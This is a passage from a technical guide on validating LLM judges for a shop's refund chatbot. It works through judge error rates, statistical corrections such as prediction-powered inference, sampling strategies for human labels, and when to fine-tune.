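The guide also suggests starting with a powerful model, so that the developers can attribute most errors to the prompt or the labels. Once the judge works, they can try cheaper models and measure how much accuracy they lose.

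Like an optimised prompt, a judge can fit its development conversations too closely, even if none of them appear in its prompt. The developers should therefore use the test set only once, after they have finished the judge. If they revise the judge after seeing the result, they need new labelled conversations for the next test.

### The refund judge's results

The refund shop uses 115 existing labels for examples and development. For the test, the support lead labels 200 fresh conversations drawn at random from the month's traffic. This takes five hours at 90 seconds each. A conversation counts as a pass if nobody reports a fault in it. A random sample contains fewer failures than hamel.dev recommends, but it shows how the judge performs on ordinary traffic.

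| | Judge fails it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert fails it | 19 | 5 | 24 |
| Expert passes it | 17 | 159 | 176 |
| Total | 36 | 164 | 200 |

The true positive rate is the share of real failures that the judge catches, 19 / 24 = 79%. The true negative rate is the share of good answers that it passes, 159 / 176 = 90%. The judge and the expert agree on 178 of the 200 conversations, or 89%.

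As with human labellers, high agreement means little when most conversations pass. A judge that passed everything would reach 88% agreement without catching any failures, so the team needs both rates.

With only 24 failures, the estimate of the true positive rate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 91%, while the interval for the true negative rate runs from 85% to 94%. If a revised judge caught 21 of 24 failures instead of 19, that would be weak evidence of an improvement.

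At the same rates, the judge would catch 950 of the 1,200 failures in a month's 10,000 conversations and wrongly flag 850 good answers. Reading all 1,800 flagged conversations would take 45 hours, which the support lead doesn't have. But just over half of them are real failures, compared with about one in eight conversations overall. In ten hours, the support lead could read 400 conversations, and would find about 211 failures if they were all flagged ones or about 48 if they were chosen at random.

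The same judge would be much less useful for detecting a rare failure. If 1% of 10,000 conversations failed, it would catch 79 of the 100 failures but wrongly flag about 956 good conversations, so only about one flag in 13 would be right.

Which error matters more depends on what the shop does with the verdicts. If a flag only sends a conversation to the support lead, a false alarm takes 90 seconds of the lead's time, while a missed failure may leave a customer without a refund they are owed. The shop could then tell the judge to fail doubtful cases. If a flag stopped the assistant's reply from reaching the customer, false alarms would be a bigger problem.

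The judge flags 18% of the test conversations, but only 12% are failures, so the shop can't report the judge's count as its failure rate without correcting it statistically. Arnal and colleagues found a different distortion when an LLM judge graded the business answers in *EuroExec*, their company's benchmark. The judge's rankings of the answers agreed with an individual expert's more closely than two experts' rankings agreed with each other, and it put the six models in the same order as the experts did. But on the five-point scale, it scored the best model higher than the experts did (an average of 4.54 against 4.14) and the weakest model lower (2.72 against 3.04). An answer needed an average of at least 3 to be acceptable, so the experts put the weakest model's average above that mark and the judge put it below.

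Running a judge several times doesn't reveal such errors. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small models scored 300 answers three times each. One gave the same score all three times for 97% of the answers and the other for 92%, yet their scores correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average human rating. Both also scored too generously, by 23 and 10 points out of 100. A shop would probably choose a newer, stronger judge today, but a stronger judge can also repeat the same mistake.

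### How far a few labels go

The refund judge learns from a handful of examples, so it matters how well such examples carry over to new cases. In *UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026), experts labelled chatbots' answers to questions about human rights as respecting or violating the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Four models then judged up to 3,356 of the answers, first with instructions only and then with four labelled examples added.

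| Judge | Violations caught, without → with examples | Good answers passed | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% → 88% | 89% → 90% | 0.890 → 0.898 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82% → 81% | 91% → 94% | 0.883 → 0.895 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 79% → 77% | 93% → 94% | 0.885 → 0.881 |
| Fanar | 26% → 45% | 99% → 97% |  0.816 → 0.862 |

The examples hardly changed the overall scores of the first three judges. They made those judges slightly more lenient, so they caught fewer violations and raised fewer false alarms. Fanar, a Qatari model that had missed most violations, became stricter and improved a good deal. Raad and colleagues conclude that examples mainly change how strict a judge is, and have less effect on its ability to tell good answers from bad ones.

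The table leaves out answers that the experts considered borderline. With the same instructions, GPT-4o-mini failed 62% of 711 such answers, while Fanar passed 91%. The examples narrowed this gap but didn't change which judges were stricter. If the refund shop switches its judge to another model, the reported failure rate could jump even though the assistant is no worse.

Developers can also leave the prompt alone and translate the judge's labels afterwards. van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, did this with up to 100 human labels per task. Let each row of a matrix **Z** stand for one item, with a 1 in the column for the judge's label and 0 elsewhere, and let **Y** record the human labels in the same way. The method calculates

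**W** = (**Z**ᵀ**Z** + λ**I**)⁻¹ **Z**ᵀ**Y**,

where **I** is the identity matrix and λ is a tiny number that keeps the calculation stable. Each row of **W** then shows, almost exactly, how often people chose each label when the judge had chosen a particular one. The method replaces the judge's label with the most common human choice. In one task, models labelled many medical conversations "non-serious" where a nurse had chosen "not medical". Translating one label into the other raised Claude 3 Sonnet's agreement with the nurse from 6% to 80%.

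The researchers, who work at Amazon, report an average relative improvement of 142% across 29 tasks and three models, but this overstates the typical gain. Two tasks with very low starting scores account for about nine-tenths of Claude's average gain. Its median gain was five percentage points, and its agreement fell on four tasks. On the fluency of summaries, all three models rose from below 5% to about 80%. This may be because the translation had mostly learned to give the most common human label regardless of the judge's output, which would be no more useful than a refund judge that passes everything.

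Translation wouldn't help the refund judge because it would leave every verdict unchanged. The expert agrees with 53% of the judge's "fail" verdicts and 97% of its "pass" verdicts, so each verdict already matches the expert's more common choice.

van den Burg and colleagues also tried putting one human example per label in the judge's prompt. Average agreement rose by about 1% for two models and fell by 1.4% for the third, with large differences between tasks. Those models date from around 2024, but the result resembles what Raad and colleagues found with newer ones.

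A judge that has to imitate one person is closer to the shop's situation. In He, Qi and colleagues' *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot replies and could prefer either one or stay neutral. Models then used one to eight of an annotator's choices to predict others by the same person. Averaged over 64 set-ups, accuracy rose from 45.2% without examples to 48.0% with them when annotators judged which reply was less harmful, and from 49.6% to 51.0% when they judged which was more helpful.

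The researchers' recommended set-up used eight examples together with the annotator's spoken reasons. It reached 58.1% on harmfulness, 9.9 points more than the same model without examples, though picking the best of many set-ups tends to overstate how well it performs. Most of the benefit came from the first four examples. Examples from the person whose labels were being predicted worked better than examples from someone else, so the models did learn something of the individual's standard. But He and colleagues found that on average the predictions were not significantly better than always guessing that person's most frequent choice.

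Deciding whether a shop applied the right refund rule is less a matter of taste than choosing between two chatbot replies, so the support lead's judgments should be easier to imitate. In the study, annotators' reasons helped the predictions more than anything else the researchers collected about them, which supports keeping the support lead's critiques. Records of what annotators clicked on often made the predictions worse.

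With thousands of labels, a team can train the judge instead. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) trained a "soft prompt", a string of numbers placed before the judge's written instructions, on 9,615 shopping chatbot replies, each rated by three people. With it, a small open model agreed with the average human rating better than two commercial GPT models did with a short written rubric. In *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges*, Ghari, Peters and colleagues (2026) trained small judges at Apple on human ratings and a larger model's explanations. In Apple's own tests, the best one had a rank correlation of 0.71 with human ratings on a safety task, compared with 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On summaries, its lead over Claude was small enough to be due to chance.

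One support lead can't produce that many labels, but another result from Janusko and colleagues is easier to use. When they replaced the short rubric for toxic language with the annotators' full guideline, the small model's agreement with people rose from −0.40 to 0.76 on Krippendorff's alpha. A second model, which had partly reversed the five-point scale, also improved. The longer guideline had mixed effects on ratings of bias and personalisation, so developers should test whether extra instructions help.

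### Why judges miss what experts see

A judge often lacks information the expert had, such as the product page for the headphones. But giving the judge the entire trace can distract it. hamel.dev recommends including only what the judge needs to assess the failure mode, then removing one piece at a time to see whether the judge's agreement with the expert changes.

Judges may also miss errors that take knowledge of the field to spot. One question in *UDHRBench* was whether a state should accept a death-row prisoner's offer to take part in medical experiments. ChatGPT answered yes, on the grounds of respect for the prisoner's autonomy. The experts marked this as a violation because international law doesn't accept consent as a justification in such a case. A judge that hasn't learned this rule may well accept the answer, since it contains no hateful language and its argument sounds sensible.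 Giving the judges general principles such as dignity and non-discrimination raised the F1 scores of the three stronger judges by less than a point, probably because they had already learned those principles in training. Rules the model can't have learned, like the one about hourly data at Honeycomb, can help more.

Other errors come from the style of an answer. Raad and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, which found that strong models agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, but tended to favour longer answers and were influenced by the order in which two answers appeared. Swapping the answers and asking again helps with the order effect, which doesn't arise when a judge grades one answer at a time. A long, courteous refusal could still get past the refund judge more easily than a blunt one. The developers can check for this by comparing the length of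 the failures the judge missed with that of the failures it caught, although five missed failures are too few to settle the question.

Models may also rate their own writing more highly, as Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported in a 2024 study that Arnal and colleagues cite. That is a reason to use a different model as the judge. According to hamel.dev, though, the same model is usually fine for a narrow pass/fail question if its verdicts match the expert's. Raad and colleagues found only small differences. Without examples, their three stronger judges agreed with the experts slightly less on answers from their own model family. The gap averaged under one F1 point when those judges had detailed instructions. Lower agreement doesn't prove favouritism, because a judge could also be too harsh on its own family. The refund shop can find out whether a different model would judge better by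 testing both models on the same labelled conversations.

Sometimes a judge gives no verdict. Fanar's safety filter blocked about a third of the human-rights answers, and it was more likely to block violations than good answers. A team that ignores missing verdicts could therefore overlook some of the worst failures. The refund shop should count the replies that get no verdict and send some of them to the support lead, particularly if angry customers use language that might trigger a filter.

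### Changing the judge after the test

Once the judge is in use, the support lead will sometimes overrule it. The shop can save each corrected verdict with its critique, then add the ones most similar to the case being judged to the judge's prompt, as Dosu does for its issue-labelling assistant. Husain has adapted Dosu's method for judges but calls it an advanced technique. The Honeycomb judge used fixed examples instead.

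The choice of conversations for review can bias the stored corrections. If the support lead reads only flagged conversations, every correction will turn a "fail" into a "pass". The stored corrections will include more and more of the judge's false alarms but none of the failures it missed, which could make the judge too lenient. The support lead should also review a random sample of the conversations that the judge passed. The test conversations must stay out of the stored corrections.

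Harmless-looking edits to the instructions can also make a judge less accurate. *When Rubrics Backfire* (2026) describes "rubric-induced preference drift", in which a natural-looking edit keeps the original criteria and passes the usual validation but changes the judge's preferences in the area where it will be used. Across several datasets and models, such edits reduced accuracy in that area by up to 27.9% while leaving scores on the validation benchmark intact. A typical edit may do far less damage.

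Suppose the refund developers add the sentence "Base your verdict only on what the customer and the assistant wrote" to stop the judge from speculating. This changes nothing for most kettles and toasters, but for headphones and smart bulbs, the product page may determine whether the item is faulty, and the judge now ignores it. If only two of the 85 development conversations involve compatibility, getting both wrong lowers agreement by just over two percentage points, and a small improvement elsewhere could hide the drop. After Christmas, when many customers return gadgets that don't work with their phones, the judge would pass many wrong refusals.

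An overall score can't show this kind of drift, so the developers should compare the old and new judge's verdicts on each type of product, including types that are rare in the development set. They should look especially for verdicts that all change in the same direction. Drift can do more harm if the shop also uses the judge to choose training data. In the experiments in *When Rubrics Backfire*, models trained on a drifted judge's preferences acquired the same bias. Correcting the rubric afterwards would not remove that bias from the models' weights.

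## Estimating quality on a large evaluation set from a few human labels

The refund shop's managers want to know how often the assistant treats faulty goods as unwanted ones. The support lead's test labels show 24 failures in 200 random conversations, or 12%. The 95% margin of error is 4.5 percentage points either way, so the true rate could be anywhere from 7.5% to 16.5%. Halving that margin would take 800 labels, or 20 hours of reading. The judge can grade the rest of the month's conversations, roughly 10,000, for the price of the model calls, and it flags 17% of them.

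### Why more grading doesn't remove the bias

With 10,000 conversations, the margin of error on the judge's 17% is only 0.7 points, but the figure is very likely too high. In the 200 labelled conversations, the judge flagged 18% and the expert failed 12%. Grading more conversations would shrink the margin of error, but the judge would keep making the same kinds of mistakes.

If θ is the true failure rate, and TPR and TNR are the judge's true positive and true negative rates, the bias is

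bias = (1 − TNR) × (1 − θ) − (1 − TPR) × θ.

The first term is the false alarms (8.5 points for the refund judge) and the second is the missed failures (2.5 points). Because both depend on θ, the bias doesn't cancel when the shop compares two months. If the failure rate fell from 12% to 5%, the share of flagged conversations would fall only from 18% to 13%. The judge would flag almost 10% of conversations even if the assistant made no mistakes.

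High agreement doesn't rule out a large bias. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge that agrees with people in a share *r* of cases can overestimate or underestimate a model's score by as much as 1 − *r*, and by different amounts for different models. At 89% agreement, two versions of the refund assistant would have to differ by more than 22 points before the judge was certain to rank them correctly. Dorner and colleagues also graded ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, using the answers of Llama-3 70B, which is right 79% of the time. The resulting ranking was badly scrambled, because a better model loses a point whenever it correctly answers a question that the judge gets wrong.

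Statistical tests on raw judge scores can therefore find differences that don't exist. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated comparisons between equally good conditions, where a sound test should report a difference 5% of the time. When biased judges used rating scales, false findings were most common when agreement between judge and humans was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers often call "almost perfect". A plausible reason is that an accurate judge adds little random noise, so tests detect a small, consistent bias more easily. With pass/fail labels, higher agreement reduced the risk, but tests still reported false differences about 37% of the time at a kappa of 0.81.

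Arawjo also tested real judges on 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics. Six models scored the essays, and their average score had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with trained raters on a sample of 120 essays, 30 per topic. A test for differences between topics gave *p* = 0.0002 on the models' scores but *p* = 0.47 on the human ratings of all 860 essays. The models had overrated essays about being busy by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and slightly underrated those about distance learning. After correction with the human ratings of the 120 sampled essays, the test gave *p* = 0.31.

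### Prediction-powered inference

The correction Arawjo used is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which measures the judge's bias on the labelled items and removes it from the judge's average. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced PPI in 2023, although Arun Chaganty and colleagues had proposed an equivalent method for older automatic scores in 2018. Counting a failure as 1 and a pass as 0, the estimate is

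PPI = (judge's mean on the unlabelled items) + (mean of human label − judge's label on the labelled items).

For the refund shop, this is 17% + (12% − 18%) = 11%.

The method works because the labelled conversations are a random sample of the same traffic. On average, the judge flags the same share of both groups, so its two means cancel out and leave the human mean. The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, but a poor judge widens the margin of error.

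With *n* labelled and *N* unlabelled items, the variance of the estimate is

Var(judge) / *N* + Var(human − judge) / *n*.

The first term is tiny when the judge has graded 10,000 conversations. The second depends on the difference between the expert's label and the judge's, which is +1 for the five missed failures, −1 for the 17 false alarms and 0 for the other 178 conversations. This difference has a variance of 0.106, the same as the expert's labels, so estimating the judge's bias from 200 conversations is as hard as estimating the failure rate from them directly. The margin of error is 4.6 points, slightly larger than without the judge.

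PPI++, a later version, gives the judge's verdicts a weight, λ:

PPI++ = (human mean) + λ × (judge's mean on the unlabelled items − judge's mean on the labelled items).

The judge flagged 18% of the labelled conversations and 17% of the others, which suggests that the labelled batch happened to contain slightly more failures than usual. The weight determines how much to adjust for this. At λ = 0 the formula ignores the judge, and at λ = 1 it is ordinary PPI. The weight that gives the smallest variance is

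λ = Cov(human, judge) / ((1 + *n*/*N*) × Var(judge)).

With pass/fail labels, the weight is the number of extra failures to expect for each extra flag. About 53% of the conversations the judge flags are real failures, compared with 3% of those it passes, so the weight is roughly 0.5, or more precisely 0.49. Applying it to the one-point difference lowers the estimate from 12.0% to 11.5%, with a margin of 3.7 points.

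The effective sample size is the number of human labels that would give the same precision without the judge:

*n*ₑ = *n* × Var(labels alone) / Var(PPI++).

Here it is about 300. The judge has done the work of 100 labels and saved the support lead two and a half hours.

In large samples, PPI++ with the best weight is at least as precise as using the labels alone. With few labels, the estimated weight can be far from the best one. Arawjo's software package, evalstats, therefore moves an uncertain weight towards a more stable value, which makes the estimate slightly less precise when the judge is very good.

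### Correcting from the judge's error rates

An older correction uses the judge's true positive and true negative rates. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges. The judge flags the failures it catches and the good conversations it mistakes for failures, so the share it flags is

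*p* = TPR × θ + (1 − TNR) × (1 − θ).

Solving for the true failure rate gives

θ = (*p* + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

For the refund judge, this is (0.17 + 0.9034 − 1) / (0.7917 + 0.9034 − 1), or 10.6%.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the margin of error that combines the uncertainty in the flagged share with the uncertainty in both error rates. For the refund shop, the margin is about 6.2 points. Having the judge grade more conversations would barely reduce it, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels. The correction uses those labels only to measure the judge and does not use the expert's finding of failures in 12% of a random sample.

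| Method | Estimated failure rate | 95% margin of error | Effective number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw average | 17.0% | ±0.7 points, ignoring bias | – |
| Expert's labels alone | 12.0% | ±4.5 | 200 |
| PPI | 11.0% | ±4.6 | about 190 |
| PPI++ | 11.5% | ±3.7 | about 300 |
| Rate correction | 10.6% | ±6.2 | about 105 |

Choi and colleagues found that this correction rarely saves labels, even with recent models. They had eight models check one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, giving 56 pairs of judge and judged model. Only six pairs would have needed fewer labels for calibrating the judge than for checking a random sample of answers by hand. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about GPT-5.5's answers 84% of the time, but using it as the judge would have taken four times as many labels as checking by hand. On MMMU-Pro, where questions include images, no pair would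 have saved labels. These results don't apply to PPI++, which also uses the human labels as a direct measurement.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when the judge can barely distinguish good outputs from bad ones, because the denominator is then close to zero. The correction can produce impossible estimates too. If the refund judge flagged only 8% of conversations, the estimated failure rate would be negative.

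The correction's main advantage is that the labelled set doesn't need the same share of failures as ordinary traffic. Ordinary PPI would give the wrong answer if developers had deliberately collected equal numbers of passes and failures for that set. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. GPT-5.4 compared 65,704 pairs of comments. On 164 labelled pairs, it recognised 87% of the similar ones and 97% of the dissimilar ones, and the researchers used those rates to correct its results for the full set. This assumes that the rates were the same across the full set.

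An equal split between passes and failures is good for measuring the true positive rate but inefficient for estimating how often failures occur. Most refund conversations are good, so a small error in the false-alarm rate affects the result more than a large error in the share of failures caught. With 100 passes and 100 failures, the refund shop's margin of error would grow to about 7.6 percentage points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes narrowing the confidence interval by adjusting the split as labels come in.

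In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, which makes fuller use of the labels. They also restrict the error rates to a range that the labels make plausible. For the refund judge's true positive rate, that range would be roughly 67% to 86%. The restriction can introduce a small bias, but it reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% in their tests. A version that treated easy and hard items separately reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

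Sometimes a team only needs to know whether the failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts that limit into a cutoff for the share of outputs the judge flags. Suppose the refund shop wants to show that its assistant's failure rate is below 15%. At exactly 15%, the judge would flag 20.1% of conversations. Because the shop has only estimated the judge's error rates, the method lowers the cutoff to 16.3%, which keeps the risk of wrongly approving a bad assistant to about 5%. The judge flagged 17%, so the assistant narrowly fails. If the shop knew the error rates exactly, the cutoff would be 19.4% and the assistant would pass easily. It would also narrowly pass with PPI++, which gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 14.6% on the failure rate. Feng and colleagues also found PPI more powerful, but they prefer their method when a team wants to see which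 errors the judge makes.

### How much labelling a judge saves

The saving depends on the squared correlation, ρ², between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. In Arawjo's form, with *N* now standing for all items, labelled or not,

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 − ρ² × (1 − *n*/*N*)).

For the refund shop's 200 labels and 10,000 other conversations, the formula gives:

| Squared correlation | 200 labels are worth | Margin of error |
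|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | ±4.5 points |
| 0.2 | about 250 | ±4.0 |
| 0.35 (the refund judge) | about 300 | ±3.7 |
| 0.6 | about 490 | ±2.9 |
| 0.8 | about 930 | ±2.1 |

Most of the benefit comes from going from a good judge to an excellent one, and grading more conversations adds little. If the refund judge graded a million conversations, the effective sample size would rise only from 302 to 306. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) reports that 3,000 judged searches gave nearly the same precision as 60,000 when combined with 30 human-labelled ones. Judging all 60,000 with Claude 3 Sonnet cost $946, and most of that spending added very little precision.

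Divekar, who works at Amazon, was measuring how many of a shopping site's first four search results were relevant. Adding the judge's scores to 30 human labels reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about what 48 human labels would have achieved alone. In a live search system, PPI ranked three versions using 100 human labels, which took experts two hours. The judge's uncorrected scores couldn't distinguish the versions. An A/B test, in which different customers saw different versions, produced the same ranking as PPI, and the best version raised daily sales by about 4%. This agreement is encouraging, but it is a single case, and a random guess would rank three versions correctly one time in six.

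R-Judge provides a more systematic test. It contains 568 conversations between users and AI assistants, with expert labels marking whether each assistant's behaviour posed a security risk. Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, had an LLM judge all of them. The judge found risks in 65.5% of conversations, compared with 52.5% for the experts. They then hid all but 100 of the expert labels and estimated the rate with GLIDE, their free software library, repeating this 1,000 times with different labels. Intervals around the judge's average missed the true rate. GLIDE's corrected intervals contained it as often as they should, and were 16% to 20% narrower than intervals from the 100 labels alone. Getting intervals that narrow without the judge would take 143 to 157 labels. The correlation between judge and experts was 0.59, almost the same as for the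 refund judge.

Arawjo suggests aiming for a squared correlation of at least 0.4, at which each human label counts for about one and a half, and abandoning a judge below 0.2. For pass/fail labels, these thresholds correspond to kappas of about 0.6 and 0.43. The refund judge is between them, with a squared correlation of 0.35 and a kappa of 0.57. The shop has already built this judge, so it is worth using to save two and a half hours a month. Building a judge for just one estimate would probably take longer than labelling another 100 conversations. Smaller projects also save less. For example, at a squared correlation of 0.4, 30 human labels and a total of 300 judged items are worth only 47 human labels without a judge.

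Dorner and colleagues proved that savings have a ceiling. If a judge is no better at its task than the model it grades, it can at most halve the number of human labels needed. For pass/fail verdicts, the reason is fairly simple. The squared correlation is the product of two numbers:

ρ² = (failure rate among flagged items − failure rate among passed items) × (TPR + TNR − 1).

For the refund judge, that is 0.497 × 0.695, or 0.35. Now suppose a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the assistant. The judge's mistakes are false alarms and missed failures, while the assistant's are the failures the judge catches and the ones it misses. Missed failures count in both totals, so the judge must raise at least as many false alarms as it catches failures. At most half of its flags are then correct, so the first number can't exceed 0.5. The second can't exceed 1, so the squared correlation is at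 most 0.5 and each label counts at most double.

Dorner and colleagues also proved that no other unbiased method can do better than PPI++ with a random sample of pass/fail labels, so the limit applies to all such methods. In their experiments, the best possible gain usually stayed below two, even for some judges that were stronger than the model they graded. The main exception was Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model than its judges. The experiments used models from 2024 and earlier, but the proof doesn't depend on how new the models are.

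A team can exceed the limit of two if judging is easier than doing the task. If a judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the assistant, the limit rises to eight. The refund judge makes 22 mistakes in 200 conversations and the assistant makes 24, so the limit is about 2.2. Giving the judge the missing product pages could therefore save more labels than any change to the statistics. A judge that gives a probability instead of a plain verdict can also help a little.

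### What the correction assumes

PPI requires the team to choose the labelled items at random, or at least with known probabilities. If the support lead labelled only flagged conversations, about 53% would be failures, and the correction would treat those conversations as typical of the whole month.

As with any test set, the team must also keep these labels separate from those it uses to improve the judge. Suppose the developers read the 17 false alarms and edited the judge's prompt until they disappeared, but the edits worked only for those conversations. The judge would now flag 9.5% of the labelled conversations but still 17% of the others. PPI would give 17% + (12% − 9.5%) = 19.5% instead of 11%. Arawjo compares even informal adjustments like these to cheating.

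The labelled and unlabelled items must also come from the same traffic, with the same versions of the assistant and the judge. Merad and colleagues say teams break this assumption most often, typically because they collected the labels earlier. If the shop applied November's labels to January's conversations, PPI would still subtract 6 points for false alarms, even if the judge was now missing many wrong refusals involving returned Christmas gadgets. The rate correction has the same weakness, because the judge's error rates can change along with the products. Teams that repeat the estimate every week also need wider intervals, because each check is another chance of a false alarm about quality.

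No correction can fix errors in the human labels. If the support lead is too strict about slow toasters, PPI will accurately estimate the assistant's failure rate by that overly strict standard. When two experts often disagree, part of the uncertainty is about what counts as a failure, and the margin of error doesn't include that.

The number of labels needed depends partly on how common failures are. evalstats does not report corrected results with fewer than 15 labels per version of an application, and Arawjo recommends at least 30. Merad and colleagues suggest at least 50 for the usual formulas, and recommend bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, for smaller sets. Arawjo warns against most bootstrap methods below 100 items, having found that they often produced intervals that were too narrow. All of these minimums are low for the refund shop, since 50 random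 conversations would contain only about six failures.

With only a few labels, a judge may agree with the expert on all of them. PPI would then treat the judge as perfect and make the estimate look far more certain than it is. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to the labelled set, one false alarm and one missed failure, and disclosing the addition in the results.

A team comparing two versions needs human labels for both, because the judge's bias may differ between them. Arawjo illustrates this with simulated data on a tool that gives written feedback. New instructions made the feedback shorter and better. The judge's agreement with the human labels had been 0.83, but it gave higher scores to long answers and rated the two versions the same. With 15 items labelled in both versions, PPI estimated an improvement of 1.43 points on a 25-point scale, close to the true gain of 1.5.

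### Choosing which conversations to label

A simple random sample takes up much of the support lead's time with conversations that the judge passes, 97% of which are fine. Stratified sampling divides the conversations into groups, takes a random sample from each, and weights the results by the size of the group. The refund shop could use the judge's verdicts as the groups:

failure rate = 0.17 × (failure rate among flagged) + 0.83 × (failure rate among passed).

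If it divides 200 labels in proportion to the size of the groups, with 34 flagged conversations and 166 passed ones, the margin of error is about 3.6 points, much the same as with PPI++. It can do better by taking more labels from groups that are large or unpredictable. Flagged conversations are less predictable because about half are failures. The best division is about 75 flagged and 125 passed conversations, which reduces the margin to about 3.2 points, as precise as about 400 labels chosen at random. This division assumes that the failure rates of 53% and 3% from the first test are roughly right. If they aren't, the estimate is still unbiased but less precise.

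This needs no correction formula, because the judge is used only to organise the sample. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting this way and adding further corrections only if they improve the result enough to justify their full cost. In the R-Judge test, stratified sampling by type of application, combined with PPI++, gave the largest gain.

Dividing labels poorly among groups can make an estimate less accurate than not grouping. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro by the model's stated confidence, then simulated checking 200 of them. When they took equally many from each group, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 points, because the high-confidence group contained most of the answers but received too few labels. Sampling each group in proportion to its size reduced the error to 2.46 points, a modest improvement on the roughly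 2.8 points expected from a simple random sample. The model's confidence was often too high, but this didn't bias the estimate because the researchers used it only to form groups.

Uncertainty-based sampling, or active sampling, gives each conversation its own chance of selection, which is higher when the judge is less sure. To keep the estimate unbiased, each human correction counts in inverse proportion to that chance:

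estimate = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ [judgeᵢ + (*s*ᵢ / πᵢ) × (humanᵢ − judgeᵢ)],

where *N* is the total number of conversations, πᵢ is the chance of selecting conversation *i*, and *s*ᵢ is 1 if the expert labelled it and 0 otherwise. An error in a conversation with a 10% chance of selection counts ten times, because the expert would have missed nine similar ones on average.

Active sampling can distort the estimate when the judge is confidently wrong. Suppose the judge is highly confident that refusing a refund for some incompatible headphones was right, so the conversation has only a 0.2% chance of selection. If the support lead labels it and finds the refusal was wrong, that one error counts 500 times and adds about five points to the estimated failure rate. To limit this effect, the shop should set a minimum chance of selection, perhaps half the average. On R-Judge, active sampling helped, but grouping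 the conversations by application worked at least as well and was easier to set up.

Some systems also change an item's chance of selection as feedback arrives. Public sites that rank chatbots may ask people for more comparisons between closely matched models. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends PPI to this case by recording each comparison's chance of selection at the time and weighting the comparison accordingly. In the paper's simulations, evaluation costs fell by up to 53%. The paper also proves that people must keep judging some randomly chosen comparisons unless the automated judge is perfect. A better judge reduces how much of this random sampling is necessary.

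### Rare failures

Random samples are a poor way to measure rare but serious failures. Suppose the refund assistant occasionally reveals one customer's address to another. If the support lead reads 100 random conversations and finds no leaks, the 95% upper limit on the leak rate is about 3%, because at that rate 100 conversations would contain no leaks only about 5% of the time. A 3% rate would mean 300 leaks a month. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the lead would have to label about 3,000 conversations and find no leaks, which would take 75 hours.

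PPI++ doesn't solve this problem. At the refund judge's error rates, the squared correlation for a failure that occurs in 1% of conversations would be only about 0.05, because so few of the judge's flags would be right. Combining the 200 labels with the judge would then give about the same precision as 211 labels alone. A sample with no failures is worse still, because the usual formulas would give a margin of error of zero for the labels alone.

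The support lead should instead read the conversations most likely to contain leaks. Suppose code flags 150 conversations in which the assistant wrote an address that doesn't match the customer's order. Reading all of them takes less than four hours and turns up nine leaks. The shop now knows there were at least nine, and the developers have nine traces they can use to find the cause.

To estimate how many leaks the code missed, the shop could label a random sample of the unflagged conversations, but even if it found none in 100, the code could again have missed about 300. It is more practical to run the code on 50 conversations known to contain a leak, some taken from past complaints and some written by the support lead. If the code catches 45 of them, its true positive rate is about 90%, and the nine confirmed leaks suggest a total of about ten. The reliability of this estimate depends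 on how closely the test cases resemble real leaks. If real leaks are harder to recognise, for example because the assistant gives only a street name, the true number is higher.

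## Fine-tuning a model on human feedback

Suppose the refund shop has repaired the search step, rewritten the prompt and tried the support lead's best examples, but the assistant still treats faulty goods as unwanted ones in 11.5% of conversations. The developers could rent a stronger model, or they could fine-tune a model to put the support lead's judgments into its weights instead of its prompt.

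### When to change the weights

Fine-tuning suits a task that stays the same for months. If a shop extends its return period from 30 days to 60, a developer can edit the prompt in a minute, but a fine-tuned model may keep refusing refunds after 30 days until somebody retrains it. A team also needs hundreds or thousands of good examples, and a reason a prompt wouldn't be enough.

Teams often fine-tune a model to make an application cheaper and faster, since a small fine-tuned model can replace a much larger one, as NVIDIA's router did. They also fine-tune when a fault persists despite clear instructions. Krishnan and colleagues found that their compiled prompts usually beat fine-tuning, but they still recommend fine-tuning when a team has thousands of labels or when people's preferences are too varied to write down as rules.

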